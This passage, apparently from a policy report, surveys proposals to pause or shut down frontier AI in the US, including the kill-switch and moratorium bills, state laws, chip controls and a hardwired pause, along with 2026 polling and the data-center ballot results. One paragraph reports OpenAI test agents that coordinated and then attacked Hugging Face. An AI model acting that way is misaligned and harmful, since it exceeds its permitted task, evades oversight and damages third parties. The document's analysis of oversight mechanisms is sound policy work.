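| AI Kill Switch Act, July | A running model that cost $100 million or more to train | When Homeland Security orders it | Introduced |
| Superintelligence ban, Sanders and Casar, September | Superintelligence, and for a time the development of advanced AI | Ban lasting, pause temporary | Introduced |
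| Anthropic's draft, October | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | When the government proves the risk in court | Circulated privately |

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium would apply nationwide, so developers could not avoid it by moving to another state. It would also ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable laws on AI safety, workers and the environment, making it harder for developers to build abroad instead.

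Sanders and Casar's bill is the only one of the five aimed directly at development. Its temporary pause would probably matter sooner than its ban, since no company has yet built a superintelligence. Many people dismissed the bill as a messaging exercise, Krueger writes, but Representative Yassamin Ansari has since called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of their agenda when the new Congress meets.

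The AI Kill Switch Act has supporters in both parties and the most specific enforcement provisions. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle a model or shut it down, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). A company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe up to $600 million. The bill exempts incidents that occur during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and this could be a serious gap. In the July incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents in an internal test of hacking skills found a way to communicate, and 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI might have argued that the whole episode was red-teaming and therefore exempt.

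Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have written the longest proposal, at 269 pages. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report on their models and accept independent verification, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. It would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years, which could leave governments with less power over developers during that time than they have now.

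In June Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act on them. The company's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it much harder for the government to act. Before blocking a model, the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Court review protects companies from the kind of order Anthropic received in June, but proving an imminent danger may be impossible when experts disagree about what a new model can do.

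None of these proposals has become law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The state laws that bind developers now

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe each new frontier model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

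New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the legislature's original ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and the fine for a repeated violation can reach $3 million.

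In 2024 California's legislature also passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that state AI laws today impose duties to report, assess and disclose, but give no one the power to stop a running system.

California's threshold is also becoming less useful. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below it, so they would not count as frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic must still publish its safety plan if it has trained any model above the threshold. Dollar thresholds have a similar weakness. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today could cost about $17 million a year from now, even if chips get no cheaper, and the AI Kill Switch Act would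 no longer cover it. Legislators would have to lower such thresholds regularly or base them on what a model can do instead.

The federal government may override the state laws before that happens. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that aims to discourage state AI regulation and directs White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal framework that would preempt state rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order can't cancel SB 53 by itself, but the Great American AI Act could suspend that law.

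### Why chips are the narrowest point of control

Several thousand local governments control land for data centers, and anyone can copy a published model or a better algorithm in seconds, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce an AI agreement, concludes that governments could therefore halt chip production entirely. It also says secret factories are infeasible today because a plant that makes frontier chips is too large and complex to hide. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, campaigners for a halt argue that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the chip supply chain.

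This gives some smaller countries unusual power. The Netherlands could delay future chip factories by stopping sales of ASML's lithography machines, and Taiwan could stop most of the world's production by closing TSMC's factories. Neither is likely to act against Washington's wishes, because Taiwan depends on American protection and ASML's machines contain American parts. But an American government that wanted to halt production would need both countries' help, and could ask for it.

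*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that chip controls are less effective than they seem. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, enforcement has gaps, and the gray market is growing faster than the agencies that police it. Chatham House therefore wants governments to combine chip controls with compute thresholds and limits on access to running models. This is a good objection to relying on export controls alone, but a halt in chip production is harder to evade because smugglers can only move chips that already exist.

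### The hardwired pause

Krueger and 26 other researchers propose replacing training chips with inference-only ones, a plan they call a "hardwired" pause. People could keep using approved AI models, but a stolen or smuggled inference-only chip would not help anyone train a better model. Krueger says this could work "without trusting China or tanking the U.S. economy".

Engineers have already built something close to such a chip. Taalas, a company with 25 employees, makes chips with a particular AI model's weights built into the circuits, and it had spent only $30 million on research and development when it launched, according to The Next Platform (2026). This design avoids the difficult problem of locking an ordinary AI chip so that its owner can't misuse it. Proposals for such locks remain largely policy ideas rather than designs that anyone could build, according to *Hardware Mechanisms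 to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026).

A fixed model also has drawbacks. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw in it, the owner may have to replace the hardware. An official body would also have to approve the models, and so would decide which companies' products the world could run. After the secrecy of the June order, many people would want to know a lot about that body before it was given that power.

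The economic cost would be large but not obviously ruinous. If the world's AI chips are equivalent to 20 million of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025, replacing them would mean retiring about $600 billion of hardware. That is roughly half the average annual American investment in AI implied by an estimate Aziz Huq cites. Owners would demand compensation. The industry now doubles its computing capacity about every seven months, so factories could in principle replace the whole stock in about that time once they had the new designs. But at that rate, waiting seven months would double the amount to replace.

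Hardwired chips are attractive mainly because the alternatives could be more expensive. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if rival governments didn't trust each other's monitoring, they might have to switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm they were off, which would end the economic benefits of running AI on them.

### How much could the missing 0.1% do?

Krueger reports that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips, but the remainder still matters. The table shows how long it would take one developer with all the missing chips to train a model of 10²⁶ operations or one the size of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The calculation uses the same stock of 20 million H100 equivalents, with each chip working at 30% of its peak speed.

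| Share missing | H100 equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | About 6 months | About 5 years |
| 1% | 200,000 | About 19 days | About 6 months |
| 10% | 2 million | About 2 days | About 18 days |

If Krueger's figure is right, then in the worst case one secret project could spend half a year training a model with about as much compute as most of the 2026 Claude models. It would need about 31 megawatts, below the 50-megawatt threshold in New York's order and much easier to hide than a gigawatt. But it would have almost no compute left for experiments, so it could copy known methods more easily than improve on them. In practice, the missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners. A larger world stock of chips would shorten all these times proportionally.

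Smuggling matters because finding 99% of the chips instead of 99.9% would cut the time from six months to less than three weeks. Investigators have found American chips in Chinese military systems, according to the Center for AI Safety. The center supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make companies prove where their chips are, for instance by measuring how quickly a chip responds to a signal or by allowing on-site audits. Those checks would be most useful if they began before a pause, since a government that starts tracking chips when it bans them will have to reconstruct years of sales.

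A larger problem is that about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022, and American officials can't confiscate a chip in Shanghai even if they know where it is. They would need China's agreement to *govern* 99.9% of chips. The hardwired pause may reduce the need for the two countries to trust each other, because inspectors could check the hardware, but China would still have to let them in.

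Algorithmic progress makes the missing chips more useful each year. If efficiency rose sixfold in a year, the six-month run would then take about a month. Progress should be slower during a pause, since researchers need compute to test ideas, but it wouldn't stop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors who monitor only declared chips can't rule out research at secret sites. Approved models could also contribute to that research unless their operators prevented it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that a halt may have to restrict work on algorithms too, which would mean watching what researchers study and publish.

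A pause based on chips would therefore weaken over time. It could plausibly hold back most developers for several years, and it would last longer if chip production stopped soon, while the stock of chips is small.

### Legal power, technical feasibility and political will

A government can fail to stop a technology because it lacks the legal power, doesn't know how, or has leaders who don't want to. Perez tried to separate the first two reasons by having two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm caused by AI. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, what was missing was mostly legal authority in cases of misinformation and economic damage, and mostly technical ability in cases of physical harm and autonomous agents. Of 40 laws and other rules on AI in the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a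 system.

| Measure | Legal power in the United States | Technical feasibility | Will in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model that runs on its developer's servers | Plausible, under export law | Proven in June 2026 | Yes, for security |
| Require a license before release | Needs a law from Congress | Feasible, though tests are imperfect | Only through informal pressure |
| Pause large training runs at home | Needs a law from Congress | Feasible at large, known sites | No |
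| Halt production of training chips worldwide | Needs new law and other countries' consent | Halting is feasible; replacement at scale is untested | No |

The president can't create a licensing system by order. An attempt without a plausible statutory basis would fail quickly in court, according to Just Security. Congress could provide that basis through its power over interstate and foreign commerce, since companies buy chips and sell AI across state and national borders. The law would probably face a First Amendment challenge, particularly if it covered the publication of weights. But the government lacks this power mostly because the people who could create it have chosen not to.

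Technology limits how long a pause could last and how much of the world it could cover, but that is not a good reason for the American government not to act at home. Five companies lead frontier development in the United States, they work at sites too large to hide, and one of them obeyed an order within one evening.

The main obstacle to a domestic pause is a lack of political will. The Trump administration has been willing to interrupt AI companies over hacking and foreign access, even at short notice and with doubtful authority, but it has refused to slow development. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, Congress could impose a pause only with his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

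## What voters want and whether elections deliver it

Washington's lack of political will doesn't reflect what voters tell pollsters. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% called it too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% called it too slow.

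### What the polls asked

Hendrix compares that poll with four others from 2026. In all five, a majority was worried about the pace of AI, but its size ranged from 55% to 77%, and the question was different in each poll.

| Poll (2026) | What it asked | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Is the *use* of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
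| CBS News/YouGov, September | Should AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September | The same choices for "powerful AI systems", with any stop or slowdown lasting until someone can evaluate their safety | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
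| Economist/YouGov, October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

CBS News and Quinnipiac asked people about a week apart what companies should do about AI development. Majorities in both polls wanted companies to slow down or stop, but the size of those majorities differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down and a point at which the slowdown would end, while CBS News's included neither. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap. In both polls, far more people wanted companies to slow down than to stop.

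The Fox News poll came before the summer's incidents with AI agents and before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, so those events didn't create the majority. In an earlier Fox News poll, which Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters chose managing AI's risks carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The result suggests that rivalry with China persuades voters less than it persuades officials, although few people will say they are against being careful.

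However, few of these people vote on the issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). AI ranked last of 13 issues in a September poll (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

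Opinion about data centers has moved faster. Half of Americans now oppose a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). Heatmap News found that support for a nearby data center fell from 43% to 21% in under a year. In Ohio, 71% favored a temporary ban on new data center construction in an October poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

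### The ballots of November 3

Voters in dozens of towns and counties also voted directly on data centers. The side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local measures, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections whose count most outlets used. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down these results. Miklian counts 42 wins out of 42, and the pollster Alex Lundry counts 46 out of 47 in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026).

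The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against a new review process for large industrial projects. Miklian leaves Harwood out because he counts only questions specific to data centers. His list otherwise nearly matches Ballotpedia's. Each has 13 measures that would have permitted or endorsed data centers, all of which failed. Miklian also has 29 measures that would have restricted or opposed them, all of which passed, while Ballotpedia has 27. Lundry's list is longer partly because it includes seven moratoriums in Maine, where Ballotpedia lists three.

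Harwood's vote is weak evidence that the town likes data centers. The proposal would have required an independent review and a public hearing for future projects, but it would not have affected Applied Digital's project already under way there, as Greenwood (2026) explains in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The mayor, who opposed the proposal, has also denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centers. Supporters blame the proposal's defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

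Elsewhere the side favoring restrictions won by large margins, with between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2% in Miklian's count. Lundry finds that it averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine cases where it didn't. But those nine include Harwood. If these are simple averages, the other eight average about 69%, so the wording mattered less than the 12-point gap suggests.

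The results did not follow party lines. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential vote, 29 had voted Republican. About 80% of voters wanted restrictions in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, as did about 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65%.

Miklian classes 32 of these 42 votes as binding and ten as advisory. In February, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put the four rezonings on the ballot, and voters overturned all of them by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In Ashville, Ohio, voters overturned their village's terms with a company that planned two data centers and a gas plant.

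Still, only about 260,000 people voted on the measures in Lundry's count, and they were not a random sample. A question usually reaches the ballot because someone nearby is already angry or worried. About 73% of these voters chose restriction, while in POLITICO's poll 50% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home. The national figure is probably the better guide to opinion in a county that has never had a proposal.

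### What decided Texas and New Hampshire

In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship with 56% of the vote after trailing Greg Abbott by six or seven points over the summer. She called for a statewide moratorium on data centers and promised days before the vote to "stop the data center takeover", as Kearney and Crooks (2026) report in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. Data centers may have contributed to Abbott's defeat, but the result alone doesn't establish that.

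The Senate race on the same ballot gives a rough check on whether Hinojosa's stronger message on data centers decided her race. The Democrat James Talarico won the Senate race with 55% to Ken Paxton's 43%, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Hinojosa finished only about a point ahead of Talarico, though one might expect her to have run well ahead of him if her message had been decisive. The comparison is imperfect because Talarico also campaigned on data centers, promising to end their sales tax exemption, and Paxton had weaknesses of his own.

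A late-October poll of 2,141 likely voters, *Texas General Election 2026* (2026), had Abbott ahead of Hinojosa by 50% to 49% and Talarico ahead by 51% to 47%. Hinojosa beat her poll number by seven points and Talarico beat his by four. Her late push on data centers might explain the extra three points, but they could also be chance, since the poll's margin of error was 2.9 points.

The same poll suggests other reasons for the result. Half of the likely voters called the economy poor, and 54% disapproved of Trump's performance. Radcliffe (2026), in *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, quotes the political scientist Calvin Jillson, who thought Abbott had done little wrong except belong to the president's party. Phillips (2026), in *Gina Hinojosa’s Win Was the Most Important of the Entire Midterms*, emphasizes Latino voters. Hidalgo County, which is 90% Latino,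 swung 40 points toward the Democrats.

The swing also went far beyond Texas. Bonatesta reports that Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats and that, as of two days after the election, Republicans had not gained ground in any chamber. Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In a year so favorable to Democrats, many of these candidates would have won on other issues.

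New Hampshire offers better, though still limited, evidence that the issue can sway elections. Krueger points out that Governor Kelly Ayotte, a vulnerable Republican, took up the call for a moratorium and won re-election. Her party lost both chambers of the state legislature the same day, so backing the moratorium may have helped her. But incumbent governors often do better than their party for reasons particular to them, and Abbott had also turned against data centers before he lost.

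Voters had their clearest influence before the election. *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) describes Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida changing their positions as the polls turned. Opposition in rural Texas, which has backed Republicans for decades, pushed Governor Abbott to retreat from his support for the industry, according to ABC News' *Texas Democrats see data centers as a winning issue* (2026). His freeze on environmental permits ended ten days after he lost the election. The state gave an administrative reason, but it could also be that Abbott no longer had to worry about voters.

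### Is a vote against a data center a vote against AI?

Krueger argues that voters "want a pause on AI development itself" and that the revolt was only partly about bills and data centers. Lundry, by contrast, thinks people were voting about the cost of living, and that data centers gave them something visible to vote against.

The ballot results don't show whether people voted for restrictions because of AI, since the measures Bonatesta lists were about zoning, size limits, tax guarantees and particular sites. Polls on AI don't show this either. If 77% of a town's voters backed restrictions and 64% thought AI was moving too fast, at least 41% would hold both views, because the two shares add up to 141%. But any of those voters could have backed restrictions only because of the water supply.

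People mostly give local reasons for opposing data centers. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the grid. Levy (2026), in *All the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*, describes conservative ranchers and farmers joining left-leaning environmental groups over drought, pollution and the loss of farmland. In a 2026 Pew survey, 38% of Americans said data centers raise home energy costs and 39% said they harm the environment, while no more than 6% thought they improved either.

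Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, studied what people write when no pollster is asking. They collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers and used a language model to label each as for, against or neutral. They then grouped 243 opposing posts by theme:

| Theme | Share of opposing posts |
|---|---|
| Use of water, electricity and other resources | 42.8% |
| Disputed approvals and secrecy | 34.2% |
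| Political opposition, including calls for a pause | 12.8% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 8.2% |

Even the political theme, whose most distinctive terms included "Bernie", "Sanders" and "pause", was mainly about construction. On this evidence, opposition to AI itself was at most a minor motive.

The study probably understates that motive, though. Koyama and colleagues told the model to label a post as opposed if it raised concerns about resources, costs or health, so resource complaints were bound to make up a large share. Their search for posts about data centers would also miss people who object to AI but never mention data centers. Their data end in January 2026, before most of the year's moratoriums. A count of posts also gives a widely read post the same weight as an ignored one. Among the opposing posts, the phrase "Bernie Sanders" drew the most engagement, though it came from only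 seven posts, mostly about his call for a pause.

Opponents also have a legal reason to talk about noise and water. Courts expect a moratorium to serve a land-use purpose, so a well-advised resident who fears AI will present noise measurements at the hearing.

The exit polls can support either side. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that a majority of voters called data centers a top issue, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed building them in their community. But voters can have several top issues, and those who name data centers may be thinking of their electricity bills rather than AI. Earlier in the year, when pollsters asked people to choose among issues, AI itself ranked near the bottom.

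Krueger is right that most Americans want AI to slow down, but the votes on data centers are poor evidence for it. The majority that opposes data centers overlaps with the majority that wants AI to slow down, but they aren't all the same people. A developer that pays for its own power, cools its chips without much water and builds farther from houses will satisfy some opponents of data centers, but do nothing for those who want AI itself to slow down.

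### Why opinion reaches data centers before it reaches AI

Majorities don't always get their way. In one of the best-known explanations, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies have more influence over decisions that attract little public notice. Miklian applies the argument to data centers. If a newspaper reports a proposed tax agreement before the vote, residents can question it instead of only complaining afterward.

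Levy writes that few people had even heard of a data center two years before the midterms. In 2026, campaigns featured data centers in hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television advertising, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

Policy on frontier models is still made mostly out of public view, as the unpublished testing framework and the private talks over Anthropic's models show. Since few voters rank AI among their main concerns, Culpepper's argument implies that they will get more of what they want on data centers than on the pace of AI. This happened in 2026, when local governments adopted hundreds of restrictions on data centers and Congress passed no law to slow AI development.

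One reason for the difference is that residents know a data center's address, the date of its hearing and the names of the council members who will vote on it. Someone who wants AI to slow down has to persuade a president and a majority in Congress, where most members represent other states or districts.

**Campaign money.** The AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections, with few visible results. Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, says the committee's network had little to show for the money. Abbott also lost, though he began the year with $105 million and Hinojosa had $3 million or $4 million.

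Supporters of regulation have money too. According to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, Public First, a rival network whose backers include the AI company Anthropic, spent roughly $12 million to help Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate whom the AI industry had made a top target. Bores lost the primary. Public First's chair, Brad Carson, had warned against reading too much into the result because other issues could decide it.

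These races don't prove that money is useless. Advertising may do little for an unpopular cause that voters already know about, but it could have more effect in a contest that few people follow. Lobbying could have even more effect after the election, when Congress is working on the details of a bill.

Voters who want slower AI also have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. A party could win over some of the 39% by campaigning on the issue. Until one does, a representative who ignores AI risks few votes, because dissatisfied voters don't expect the other party to do better.

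That may be changing among Democrats, some of whom now want an AI pause at the top of the agenda. But the midterms did not give them a clear mandate for one. Ruddock notes that their voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration raids. In any election, voters make a single choice that covers all such issues.

### Who has the right to decide

If a county's voters block a large data center, they affect people elsewhere in the country who might have used its AI but had no vote. The electorate can be tiny, as in Harwood, where only 430 people voted. Local decisions can also fail to represent the county itself. Miklian cites research showing that homeowners with time to attend hearings have disproportionate influence over what gets built.

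The best answer is that the county is only declining to host the project. Its residents would live with the noise and the demand for water, while most of the benefit would go elsewhere. Developers can still offer better terms or build where residents want the project. Local voters are also using a power that their state and Congress could take away but haven't.

They also do not seem to be defying the national majority, because no national vote has approved the construction boom and most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

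The objection is stronger when a county acts to slow AI. That decision affects everyone, including patients who might benefit from a faster discovery, whereas a decision about noise mainly affects the people who would hear it. A county has no special claim to set the pace of AI for everyone. Its residents can reasonably vote their consciences, but a legislature that represents everyone affected should settle the question.

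By the same reasoning, AI companies have an even weaker claim, because their decisions about pace also affect everyone and the public can't vote the companies out. On *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulating AI.

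Critics can fairly reply that admitting the problem doesn't solve it. Amodei still decides when Anthropic trains its next model. Anthropic's draft bill, which requires proof in court, would leave most decisions about pace with the companies. Karpf's objection to self-regulation also applies. If the leading developers agreed on limits among themselves, the pace might be safer, but the public would have no more say in it than before.

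AI companies have some democratic permission to set the pace of development. They operate under laws that elected legislatures wrote, an elected president considered a slowdown and rejected it, and voters can punish the politicians who decided to leave the pace to the companies. But that permission is weak, because Trump's voters chose him for many reasons and, in most of the polls that Hendrix compares, a majority of Republicans think AI is moving too fast.

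Gold reports on a poll in which Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. A new group launched by Bores sponsored the poll, and few people would choose billionaires when the question is worded that way. Acting on that preference requires an institution, but Balara found little consensus on who should regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, the largest group trusted neither of the parties that would have to write the law.

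## What a citizen can change and by which route

People who trust neither party on AI can still use existing institutions. Some make decisions about a single data center, and a few could affect the AI models themselves. The routes where citizens can win most easily generally have the least effect on the pace of frontier AI.

| Route | What it can change | A result so far | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
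| Planning hearing or local ballot | One site | Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned four rezonings | The developer can sue or build elsewhere |
| Utility commission | Who pays for power plants and lines | 23 states had approved special rates for very large customers by May 2026 | Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost |
| Tax law | A project's cost and the state's revenue | Arizona froze its sales tax exemption through 2029 | Other states still offer exemptions |
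| Disclosure rules | How early residents learn of a project | Microsoft, Amazon and Google gave up nondisclosure agreements with governments | Knowing about a project doesn't stop it |
| State law | Siting, safety reporting and the use of AI | California makes frontier developers report safety incidents | Congress can override it |
| National law | Anything up to the pace of frontier models | None yet that slows development | The president can veto it |
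| Lawsuit | A company's conduct, possibly its development work | Florida has asked a judge to put OpenAI's new models under outside oversight | Courts are slow and may refuse |
| Employees and customers | A company's conduct | A resignation helped start the September debate about slowing AI | Companies can ignore them |

### Hearings, electricity rates and taxes

A planning hearing gives residents the most direct say, especially in the first six months after a developer announces a project. But a town that rejects a project may have to defend that decision in court. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 residents, rejected a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and won a settlement that lets them build, as Schneier and Sanders (2026) recount in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*.

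Utility commissions get less attention than town councils, but their decisions cover most of a state. They can approve large-load tariffs, which make very large customers pay for the grid equipment they need. The count of 23 states comes from a sustainability adviser quoted in Okoone's *US data center restrictions are breaking old AI cost assumptions*.

Georgia's voters elect their utility commissioners. In 2025 two Democrats unseated Republican incumbents with more than 62% of the vote, in races that State of AI describes as dominated by power bills and data center demand. One of them, Peter Hubbard, won again in November 2026, and another Democrat took an open seat. From January, Democrats will hold three of the five seats.

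The new majority takes over after Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, agreed to supply an OpenAI data center in Savannah. Sanders (2026), in the Newsweek article *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*, puts the data center's demand at 3,200 megawatts. That is more than one and a half times the capacity OpenAI used everywhere at the end of 2025. The public version of the contract is heavily redacted and omits the energy prices and construction costs.

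Georgia Power says the deal is worth $15 a month to a typical customer. Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator* (2026) explains that the $15 is "downward pressure" on rates, meaning data center revenue would offset future increases, so bills may not fall. Hubbard plans to hold hearings on why bills are high and to scrutinize the utility's requests to add generation more closely. Kristin Phillips of Emory University expects the commission's decisions to change immediately, but household bills to take longer.

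Higher electricity rates protect other customers more than they discourage construction. Power for a site like Amazon's in Indiana, running constantly at 1.1 GW, would cost about $480 million a year at an illustrative price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price would add another $480 million a year, about 1.4% of the $35 billion the site cost. A commission has more influence over construction when it decides whether a utility may build the power plants that new data centers need.

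Tax exemptions affect developers more because they usually cover the servers, the most expensive part of a data center. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that repeal could raise a project's costs by 7% or more. Arizona's freeze followed public pushback against proposed projects (Priest, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, 2026). Ohio suspended its exemption after the cost reached nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, almost 12 times the state's projection of $136 million (Seattle DJC, *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers*, 2026).

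If every state ended its exemption, costs rose by 7%, and developers kept their budgets fixed, developers would build about 6.5% less. That is close to the 6% of 2027 capacity that SemiAnalysis expected local moratoriums to delay. The calculation used for the moratoriums would then put the delay to frontier models at about 9 to 27 days.

The real effect would be smaller, because developers could borrow more and many states want to keep their exemptions. As of April, Texas was giving up more than $1 billion a year (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*). Virginia has approved the country's first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use but kept an exemption worth a billion dollars (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Still, a state that ends its exemption gains even if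 the developer builds anyway, because it collects the tax.

### Ending secret negotiations

Residents can't make good use of the months after an announcement if officials have already spent years negotiating in private. In March 2023, Pima County, Arizona, signed a nondisclosure agreement with Amazon about Project Blue, the data center that Tucson's council rejected more than two years later. According to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026), the county couldn't reveal even that the talks existed without Amazon's written consent, unless public-records law required it.

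Microsoft gave up secret data center agreements in March 2026, Amazon in October and Google soon afterward, while Meta said it was reviewing its own. In *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*, Cooter (2026) expects people to see these decisions as a sign that protests are beginning to work. Local journalism also helped, as WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) reports that the three companies promised more openness after the station uncovered secret agreements across Georgia.

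A voluntary promise leaves gaps. Amazon has not said whether it will release governments from agreements they have already signed, and one of Google's agreements with a Georgia water authority had pages of redactions. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants to ban public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers and require operators to publish their water and energy use. His plan would also end the state's last tax break for new data centers, but it needs the legislature's approval, Robinson notes in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

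### Legislatures and courts

State legislators can change the rules for every data center site in their state and regulate what AI companies disclose and how people use AI. Only Congress can set one pace for all American developers. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November and stress the need to regulate AI. But President Trump could still veto a pause. A bill to protect electricity customers may have a better chance, since the Ratepayer Protection Act had already advanced in the House by July.

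Some groups have gone to court instead. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI.

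The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including using AI to improve itself and developing superintelligence. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. They cite recent attacks by AI systems and the executives' own warnings as evidence. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes their argument that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

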